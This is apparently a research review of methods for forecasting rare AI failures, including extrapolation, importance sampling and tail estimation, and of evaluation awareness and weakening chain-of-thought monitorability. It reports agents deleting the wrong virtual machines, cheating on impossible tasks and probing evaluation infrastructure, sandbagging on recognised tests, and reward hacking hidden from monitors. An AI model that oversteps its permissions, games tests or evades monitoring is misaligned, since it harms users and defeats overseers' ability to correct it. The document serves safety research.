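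OpenAI has since partly confirmed one forecast for coding agents. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it predicted that the model would commit more "severity 3" acts than GPT-5.5. These are acts that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of the model's use inside the company found increases similar in size to those predicted. In one case, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others.

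OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecasts that Astra will commit fewer acts at severity 3 or above than GPT-5.6 Sol. On 54,218 replayed tasks, the monitor flagged 34 such acts by Astra and 73 by GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original tasks, which several models had carried out. Replays of agent tasks are therefore easier for models to recognise as tests than the GPT-5.2 chat results suggest.

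Some of Astra's improvement could come from behaving better when it suspects a test. OpenAI removed every task in which either model showed such awareness, and Astra still had 57% fewer severity 3 flags. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the whole improvement, but the filter could catch only suspicions that the models wrote down. OpenAI also found that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. The monitor relies on the chain of thought, so the drop in flags could be partly due to the monitor having less evidence.

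### Replaying public conversations

The method normally requires private conversations that only the developer holds. To see whether outsiders could use it, Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset collected in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to have their chats published. The forecasts had an average multiplicative error of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. In predicting which of two models would misbehave less in a category, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

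Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. The forecast and real rates correlated at 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That error would be too large to set a precise limit, but the real rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so the forecasts still helped separate common failures from rare ones. Replaying the old conversations also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in real use, although no model had shown that behaviour when users wrote those conversations.

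The forecasts were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including lying about tools and falsely promising to work in the background. Multiplicative errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. A few extreme misses probably account for much of that figure, because the average error they report across all misalignment categories is only 3.6. Still, weaker forecasts are unsurprising here, since about two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

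Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it about tripled, probably because a confident answer gives little sign of doubts that the model expressed only in its reasoning.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of these models also had published scores from the auditing tool Petri, whose staged conversations are meant to provoke serious misconduct. The two rankings were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Everyday chats may therefore reveal something about how a model behaves when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also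 suggest another explanation, that Petri's overall scores mostly reflect common faults such as complying too readily or making things up. The agreement between the rankings doesn't show which explanation is right.

### What a replay leaves out

A replay ends after one answer, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded. A new model that flatters users more might draw them into longer and more personal conversations, but the replay would contain only the first flattering answer in each. For the same reason, replays can also miss failures that build up over many exchanges. Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, but they describe those experiments as preliminary. A simulated user would also have to change behaviour as real users do, and that change would itself have to be forecast.

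The conversations also reflect what people used the old model for. If the new model can control a computer and the old one could not, the past conversations contain no requests for that. People may also bring harder or riskier tasks to a more capable model even if the product stays the same. The successful forecasts were for consecutive GPT-5 models released a few months apart, so they are weak evidence about how well the method would work for a release that introduces a major new ability.

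The ChatGPT study also misses some existing uses, because it excluded temporary chats, attached files and people who withheld their data. Someone planning a crime has reason to choose the more private settings, so the real rate of serious misuse could be higher than the study's figures, both before and after release. Checking a forecast against traffic with the same exclusions would not reveal any such underestimate.

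The number of replayed answers limits how rare a failure replay can detect. OpenAI puts the lowest rate it could measure in these experiments at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of a million.

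## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in testing

A model can pass every test and still fail many times in use, because users run far more conversations than any tester can. Suppose a model fails in a share p of uses and a tester runs n independent trials. The chance that all n go well is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so a tester who has seen no failures can be 95% confident only that

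p < 3/n

After 100,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which would mean 30,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower that upper bound to one in a billion, the tester would need three billion trials without a failure. The same limit applies to replays of past conversations.

An overseer can learn more from the same number of trials by measuring how close each one came to failing, then extrapolating. The overseer can also make failures more common on purpose, count them, and adjust the count for the increase.

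### Near misses in a clean test

A single answer shows only whether a behaviour occurred, while a query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the behaviour, can be anything from 0 to 1. A query that produces harmful instructions once in 100 attempts is much more likely to cause trouble than one that does so once in a billion, but both would probably pass a test with one answer per query.

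*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a test misses when it takes only one answer to each request. The researchers gave 313 openly harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the safeguards, to five open models trained to refuse them. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing its most probable next token, and then took 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each.

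| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one attempt | Requests with at least one, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and in samples this large even rare mistakes by the judge can distort the results. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never misbehaved. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge was more accurate than that, at least on that model's answers.

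### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use elicitation probabilities to forecast the worst query in a deployment much larger than the test. They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Its central result is that, under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation probabilities follow the one called Gumbel, once they have converted each probability p into a score:

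ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. It is about −1.9 for p = 0.001, −1.5 for p = 0.01 and 0.4 for p = 0.5.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. In a Gumbel tail, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. At that score S = 1/n, so −log n = aQ(n) + b, and

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

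The forecast probability for the one-in-n query is then exp(−exp(−Q(n))). To find a and b, Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred queries and fit the line to the ten highest scores. They ignore the rest because ordinary queries provide little information about the most dangerous ones.

In this model, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the one-in-100 query has p = 0.001 and the one-in-1,000 query has p = 0.01. Then −log p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, which is a drop of a third, and the line (with a ≈ −5.7 and b ≈ −15.6) continues as follows:

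| One query in | −log p | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 0.26 |

If the same line held for the less risky queries, a test with one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have more than a 90% chance of missing the behaviour. Yet a deployment with 100,000 queries would probably include a query that produces the behaviour in about one of every eight answers.

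The worst query is only part of the risk. If each of n queries gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the chance that at least one produces a failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues call this chance the *aggregate risk* and forecast it by drawing elicitation probabilities from the test results and the fitted tail.

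### How well the extrapolation did

For the misuse tests, Jones and colleagues used a helpful-only version of Claude to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most of these tests, they defined the elicitation probability as the chance that the model would give one particular sentence of harmful instructions. Computing this probability takes a single pass through the network, but the measure leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

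The researchers made forecasts from 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast probability was within a factor of ten of the true one 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. This is worse for safety because a forecast that is too low gives false reassurance.

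The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of 50. Since 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of 3,000 or more. Most of these errors were in forecasts of tiny probabilities, however, and the average absolute error was always below 0.02.

Forecasts of how often dangerous queries occur were better. Jones and colleagues predicted the share of queries on which the probability of a key word in the instructions would pass a threshold of between 0.1 and 0.9, though almost no query in their test sets passed it. Their forecasts were typically off by a factor of 6 to 7, compared with at least 2,000 for forecasts using the bell curve. When the tail is steep, a small error in its height causes a large error in frequency, so the choice of method matters more for these forecasts.

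A more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled 100 to 500 full answers per query and counted those that contained the key word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The method also worked on queries not designed as attacks. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up as, for example, a medical or sales assistant. Under each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions with two options, one of which involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself or important information elsewhere. The forecast for the worst prompt was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve forecast. An overseer would need forecasts for the questions where no tested prompt had made the model prefer the bad option, and on those the errors were 0.14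 and 0.18 respectively. The method's advantage disappeared when the researchers averaged results over sets of ten questions. Multiple-choice answers may also differ from what a model does when it can act freely.

These deployments were at most a thousand times larger than the tests. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line by six orders of magnitude, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecast during deployment, as each day's traffic adds data about the tail and shortens the remaining extrapolation.

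### Where the error comes from

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out why these forecasts fail. For the highest score in a deployment, they show that

forecast − actual ≈ noise + curvature − missing kinds

The *noise* comes from which queries happen to end up in the two samples. Apart from its scale, it has the same distribution for every model. With ten fitted scores, it tends to make forecasts too high, because the standard fitting procedure slightly overestimates how common the top scores are, so the fitted tail climbs too fast. This probably helps explain why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were more often too high than too low.

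*Curvature*, a bend in the tail where the forecast assumes a straight line, can make the forecast too low or too high. In the worked example, −log p shrank by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. If it shrank by half with each tenfold increase beyond 1,000 queries, the one-in-100,000 query would have p = 0.32 instead of the forecast 0.13. If it shrank by only a tenth, p would be 0.02.

The third term is the most worrying for an overseer because it always makes the forecast too low. Suppose 0.32% of queries belong to a rare and dangerous kind. A test of 44 queries has an 87% chance of including none of them, while a deployment of 891 queries has a 94% chance of including at least one. If the test includes none, the fitted line describes only the common queries, and fitting it more carefully will not reveal the rare ones.

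Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chats. The score was the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast for each of the eleven models was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, the factor was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest.

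These figures use the worst size for each model, which makes them look bad, and 44 prompts is less than half the smallest test that Jones and colleagues used. But larger samples did not solve the problem. On a closely related score for Qwen3-0.6B, forecasts for ten times as many prompts were too low when made from 1,000 prompts, about right from 5,000 and too high from 25,000. Forecasts of other measures, such as reply length, were too high on average, probably because the scores level off near a maximum while the forecast line keeps rising. Because the errors go in both directions, an overseer can't correct them by adding a standard safety margin.

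These forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source. When Schwarzer and Niekum tested a model on the mildest kind of attack and deployed it against stronger kinds, the forecast's average squared error, measured in orders of magnitude, rose from 3.1 to 13.8. They also prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still have tails that differ by any amount. A dangerous kind of query that makes up 2 in every N is enough to change the worst case among N queries, but it hardly affects an average.

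### Training a model to fail predictably

No forecaster can do well using only the common queries if they carry no information about the rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large mock deployment. They fit the line to the test set, measure how far it misses the highest scores in the mock deployment, and adjust the model's weights to reduce the squared error.

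A model could satisfy this objective by becoming more dangerous, since raising the risk of common queries also makes the line fit. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that works by raising a query's risk.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested their method in a game where a model must keep a password secret. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others. Their method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model only to leak less, or correcting the forecast afterwards, cut the error by a factor of less than 6. In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps, which were missing from most test sets. The method did no better than ordinary training for a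 higher score (factors of 14 and 15), although correcting the forecast afterwards improved its results more.

The factor of 60 has limited practical value because training also reduced the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and an overseer has little need for an accurate forecast of a risk that small. A gentler version of the training, designed to leave the model's behaviour and overall level of risk almost unchanged, gives more relevant results. It cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder password game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts, where forecasts improved for 33 of 40 held-out sets. Because the errors are squared, a factor of 3.2 reduces a typical miss of two orders of magnitude to about 1.1.

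Earlier runs on the toxic prompts had seemed more successful, but the trained models had stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks. The penalty meant to preserve normal behaviour had been applied to the wrong token, and Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence. After the gentler training, the models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

A model trained against a risk score may also learn to lower the score without becoming safer. In the password game, the score covers only the first token of the reply, so a model could still leak the password later in the reply. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of several 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies, and the trained model leaked it in none. By the 3/n rule, the trained model's leak rate could still be as high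 as about 1 in 2,700, or higher if replies to the same prompt tend to fail together.

The method also requires the developer to score a deployment-sized set of prompts during training, which is the work forecasting is meant to avoid. Doing so is worthwhile only if the developer later needs many forecasts from small tests. The largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters. The new prompts were always of kinds that had appeared in training, so the results don't show that a trained model would fail predictably on a kind of query nobody had thought to include.

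### Sampling failures on purpose

*Importance sampling* avoids extrapolation. The overseer samples from an altered model that misbehaves often, then corrects for the alteration. Let π(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x to a certain query, and u(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. From k answers by the altered model, the estimate for the original is

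(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · π(xᵢ)/u(xᵢ)

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the altered one does so 20% of the time, with every harmful answer 2,000 times as likely as before. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 will be harmful. Each counts for 1/2,000, so the estimated rate for the original model is (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, the overseer would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones.

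Angell and colleagues built the altered model by adding to the original's activations a direction that weakens refusals. To keep it close to the original, they could mix the two models' predictions or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They had only 10,000 direct samples per query to compare against, so their estimates for much rarer events, some below one in a billion, remain unconfirmed.

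Because these estimates take less compute, researchers could also study how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to get round the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. A low estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will answer users who word the same request differently.

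The main technical difficulty is that the ratio π(x)/u(x) is a product of one ratio for every token, so small differences multiply. If the two models differ by 5% on each of 100 tokens, always in the same direction, the ratio changes by a factor of about 130. A more dangerous problem is that the altered model may miss some kinds of failure. If it almost never produces the kind that accounts for 99% of the real risk, most estimates will be 100 times too low, and the sample will not reveal the error.

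Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to control both problems by training the altered model to make the event more likely, and pulling it back towards the original when the sampling weights become unstable. This requires no examples of the failure, but it does require a graded signal that shows whether the model is getting closer to it. They tested the method on over 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, using models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million that depend on particular tokens appearing, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after accounting for training. On the smaller model, with 128 answers per estimate, 95% of repeated estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

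Some methods need no altered model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the model's internal activations to identify unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event, and spend more of their samples on those. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search that edits an answer step by step and accepts or rejects each edit. Yang and colleagues tried that search on events with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000 and found none of them.

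### Rare inputs and estimates of zero

These methods estimate the risk from one query. Other researchers hold the model's choices fixed and estimate how often a random input triggers a failure. Kim, Gu and colleagues did this in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) for school mathematics problems whose details can be varied. They learned which versions of a problem tend to cause errors, sampled more of those, and needed up to 156 times fewer answers than with uniform sampling. Models with indistinguishable scores on standard benchmarks had quite different failure rates.

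Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied a simpler case, the chance that a random input makes a tiny model output one particular token. They gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model and checked its estimates against the token's frequency in about 4.3 billion runs. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the output and corrects for oversampling them, beat methods that fit a distribution to the model's activations and extrapolate into its tail. But if the search finds no such inputs, the estimate is zero, which an overseer could mistake for evidence that the model is safe.

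Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular code, but the code's probability is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. They hope that a better understanding of a model's internals will allow similar calculations for failures that no search can find.

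Estimates of zero also complicate scoring. Wu and Hilton score an estimate by the ratio r of the true probability to the estimated one:

loss = r − ln r − 1

Under the loss Wu and Hilton used, an estimate ten times too low scores 6.7, while one ten times too high scores 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so they had to adjust the estimates using the true probabilities, which a real overseer would not have. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) replace this loss with one that stays finite and lets the user choose how much more an underestimate counts than an overestimate. Their own estimator was the best or close to it when both kinds of error counted about equally, but an older one that tends to overestimate could beat it when underestimates counted far more.

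Importance sampling can also be dangerous in practice because it works by making severe failures happen, and Schwarzer and Niekum give this risk as a reason to prefer extrapolation. The risk is tolerable when the failure is text that nobody will read, but much less so when the altered model is an agent with access to real tools.

### Estimates without access to the model's weights

Outsiders usually can't alter a company's model or see the probabilities of its answers. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only prompts and responses. The researchers use a small open model to turn random numbers into prompts of 40 tokens. They run 1,000 of these prompts and keep the 10% that produce the worst responses. They then make small changes to the random numbers behind those prompts, keeping a change only if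 the new response is at least as bad as the mildest response in that 10%. This gives a new set of 1,000 prompts, and the process repeats until enough responses are as bad as the target level.

Each round that keeps the worst tenth contributes a factor of 0.1 to the final probability. For example, Eshra and colleagues estimated how often Qwen3-14B would write at least 20,000 tokens in response to such a prompt. The worst tenth of the first set of responses were at least 330 tokens long, and the worst tenth of the second were at least 562. In the third set, 39.4% reached 20,000. The estimate from 2,800 responses is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.394, or about 0.4%.

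The method also worked on commercial models. At their long-reasoning settings, the estimate for the same length was 1.3% for GPT-5.4 (from 1,900 responses) and 0.03% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (from 3,700). Direct sampling would need about 30,000 responses from Claude to find ten such cases. Eshra and colleagues compared their average estimates with direct sampling in four settings, and the two agreed in all four.

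These probabilities apply only to the artificial prompts, which are mostly strings of unrelated words. Claude's safety filter blocked 73% of them. Using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The figures can therefore help compare models on the same prompts, but they don't forecast how often users will see the behaviour. Eshra and colleagues also tested only over-long and repetitive output, where researchers can measure how close each response came to the target. An agent that deletes a database may show no measurable progress towards doing so beforehand, which would leave the method with nothing to guide its search.

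| Method | What the overseer needs | What the probability covers | Reported cost and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Elicitation probabilities for 100 to 1,000 queries | New queries from the same source | Within a factor of 10 in 72% of forecasts of the worst query |
| Sampling from a steered model (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights and a reliable judge | Answers to one query | 10 to 20 times fewer samples, checked to about 1 in 10,000 |
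| Sampling from a trained model (Yang and colleagues) | Model weights and a graded signal for training | Answers to one query | Over 800 times as efficient below 1 in 10 million, on small models |
| Black-box estimation (Eshra and colleagues) | Responses and a graded measure of severity | Artificial prompts | 200 to 3,700 responses, matching direct sampling in four settings |

Extrapolation needs elicitation probabilities, which importance sampling can estimate with little compute, so the two methods can work together. Angell and colleagues estimated the risk for 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and used the results to predict the chance that the worst of the remaining 70% would exceed a given level of risk. The predictions were close, but the test was easy because rewordings of the same 309 requests appeared in both groups. Even together, the two methods can't account for kinds of request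 missing from the evaluation set, or for behaviour that a model withholds during tests.

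## Systems that behave differently when observed

More samples help an overseer find rare failures, but they can't reveal behaviour that a model never shows in tests. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, explains why. For two hypotheses A and B about a model:

odds of A over B after testing = odds before × P(results | A) / P(results | B)

The fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. If the results are equally probable under both hypotheses, the ratio is 1, and the odds stay the same however many results there are.

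Suppose an overseer considers three hypotheses. Under A, the model always behaves well. Under B, it behaves well in every test but misbehaves in 20% of real uses. Under C, it misbehaves in 1% of tests and 1% of real uses. The overseer starts with probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, and the model then passes 1,000 tests. Under C, the chance of that was 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000, so the tests all but eliminate C. A perfect record was certain under both A and B, so the odds between them are still 6 to 1. The probability of A rises to about 86% and that of B to about 14%.

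The overseer is right to be more confident in A, but B has also become more likely. The expected rate of misbehaviour in real use has risen from 2.3% to 2.9% because the tests ruled out the milder of the two bad hypotheses.

Suppose hypothesis A is that a model behaves well whether or not it is being tested, and hypothesis B is that it misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise a test. Clean test results fit both equally well only if the model recognises every test. If it fails to recognise 5% of tests and, under B, misbehaves in a fifth of those, it fails 1% of all tests, and 300 clean results favour A over B by 20 to 1. If it fails to recognise only one test in 1,000 and still misbehaves in a fifth of those, evidence of that strength takes about 15,000 tests.

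*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a general version of the result. If two models would act identically on every input a test can present, given every cue the test can contain, then every possible test record has the same probability for both, and no way of reading the record can tell them apart better than chance. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, to depend on such cues. It complied perfectly when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation, but its behaviour diverged when the prompt conveyed the same purpose indirectly. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore produce such a model, though the experiment doesn't show how often this happens by accident.

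### Divergence with and without intent

Sometimes the tests never include the condition that triggers the behaviour. The model that gave dangerous advice about fishing trips but not road trips did not need to recognise a test or hide anything. UK AISI found one such condition by accident when it misconfigured an evaluation of hacking ability, making the task impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure. Solvable tasks would probably not have revealed this behaviour.

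Several motives can also fit the same behaviour. One model may aim to solve the user's problem and another to get a high score. Both models act the same way as long as the scorer judges correctly, and act differently only when the scorer is absent or mistaken. This difference doesn't require deception, because the score-seeking model need not know whether it is in a test.

Evaluation awareness is a separate cause, and even this doesn't require intent. Santos-Grueiro illustrates it with agents that must cross a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but appear only half the time in real use. One agent avoids lava everywhere. A second has learned to steer by the guardrails and fails without them. A third tries to take as few steps as possible, following the safe path where guardrails are dense and taking a risky shortcut otherwise. All three pass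 every test, but only the third uses the guardrails to serve a different aim. Training on layouts without guardrails would probably fix the second agent, while the third might learn to rely on another cue.

A model can also mistake real use for a test. An agent took unexpected actions in the real world during a UK AISI evaluation, and UK AISI could not establish how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario. If it did believe this, the incident is weaker evidence about what the agent would do when it knew the consequences were real.

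### Test recognition and visible reasoning in 2026

The comparison of replays with ordinary tests showed that models recognise many tests. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that, in a November study by OpenAI, six models wrote that they suspected a test in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real coding sessions. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in GPT-6 Astra.

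The new model's scores on tests of dangerous biological knowledge hardly improved. Mowshowitz suspects that it also recognized these tests and underperformed, consciously or not. But one outside evaluator found large improvements in the same area, so the flat scores may reflect the choice of tests. OpenAI cautions that the absence of observed failures in GPT-6 Astra does not establish its reliability across settings.

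The chain of thought could distinguish A from B, because a model that plans to misbehave may write the plan down. This works best if the model has to write out its reasoning to solve hard problems and can't easily control what it writes, but both properties weakened during 2026.

In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' limited control over their reasoning as a safeguard. OpenAI later tested how often models followed instructions to modify their reasoning. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed them in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. OpenAI published the Astra results in September, and by then a safety argument that relied on the March finding would have needed replacing.

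Models can also do more than before without writing down their reasoning. UK AISI gave them mathematics problems and allowed no written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only 6-minute problems, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), whose technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* is the source of these figures, conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

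OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without writing out their steps when they have certain changes of architecture or lower *perplexity* (e raised to the power of the pretraining loss). It also finds that reinforcement learning and training on text written by models can increase a model's control over its chain of thought.

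The link with perplexity is useful to forecasters because developers predict pretraining loss more reliably than any other property. If the amount of unwritten reasoning follows the loss closely enough, an overseer could forecast before a training run how much of its reasoning the model will leave unwritten. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, asks all the leading companies to publish this relationship, as OpenAI has done.

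These measurements show what models can do rather than what they tend to do. OpenAI says its findings on evasion come largely from tests in which the model is told to evade monitoring, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. The ability to alter reasoning doesn't prove an intent to deceive, and in some trials models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors, as the Russian business magazine Инк reports. UK AISI found that models still struggle to control reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words. However, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a trend, and a signal that works today can stop working with the next model.

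A monitor can miss more violations when it also reads the model's reasoning. Exame reports that in one of UK AISI's simulations, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions, but 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Nobody has published an explanation. UK AISI points to the risk that models from the same family share blind spots, and a plausible justification may also mislead the monitor.

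### What experts expected

UK AISI had predicted this decline in May. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities, and combined the interviews with a literature review and their own analysis. They identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, and judged how likely each was to happen before AI fully automates AI research and how much damage it would do. They used "likely" to mean a probability of 55% to 75%.

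| Source of evidence | Judgement in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | The most informative signal at present, but under significant pressure |
| Actions alone | A minimum level of oversight, insufficient by itself |
| Behaviour in evaluations | Test recognition already threatens the validity of some audits |
| Memory and architecture | Models that store memories in unreadable form, or keep learning during use, could undermine oversight |
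| Internal activations | A promising backstop, but too immature to make up for losses elsewhere |
| Training for honesty | Promising and mostly at an early stage, with doubts about whether it carries over to real use |

These predictions are judgements, and UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that the experts disagreed on important points, including whether *honeypots* (staged opportunities to misbehave) provide meaningful evidence at all. The December measurements match the predicted direction for visible reasoning, but they also come from UK AISI and don't test most of the other predictions.

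Taylor, the lead researcher, personally thought that people can usually catch current models deliberately doing something bad, for example by reading the models' reasoning or because the models admit it. But Taylor worried that this depends on conditions that may not last.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes directly tracking five conditions that must all hold for monitoring a model's reasoning to work, with an indicator for each. Because the conditions form a chain, one failure can set off several indicators, and the earliest failed condition in the chain shows where monitoring first failed.

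### How training can spoil an indicator

An indicator can also stop predicting later behaviour because developers train the model to produce good readings. Suppose a model cheats on 20% of tasks, and a monitor that reads its chain of thought flags 90% of cheating attempts and 5% of honest ones. An honest attempt is then 9.5 times as likely as a cheating one to go unflagged (0.95 / 0.10), and only 2.6% of unflagged attempts are cheats.

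The developer now penalises the model during training for every flag. The model can avoid the penalty by learning to work honestly or by learning to cheat in ways the monitor misses. If training turns two thirds of the flagged cheating into honest work, hides the rest from the monitor and eliminates the false alarms, the model will cheat on 8% of tasks and the monitor will flag nothing.

Cheating has fallen by more than half. But 8% of unflagged attempts are now cheats, three times the earlier share, and the likelihood ratio of a clean reading has fallen from 9.5 to 1, so a clean reading is no longer evidence against cheating. An overseer who still interprets clean readings by the old figures will underestimate how much cheating remains, and will have no flagged cases to reveal the mistake.

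*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an experiment in which Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks with a monitor that looked for reward hacking in its reasoning. The model learned to hack without making this obvious in its reasoning. Paul Christiano, who helped invent training models on human preferences, similarly says in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating.

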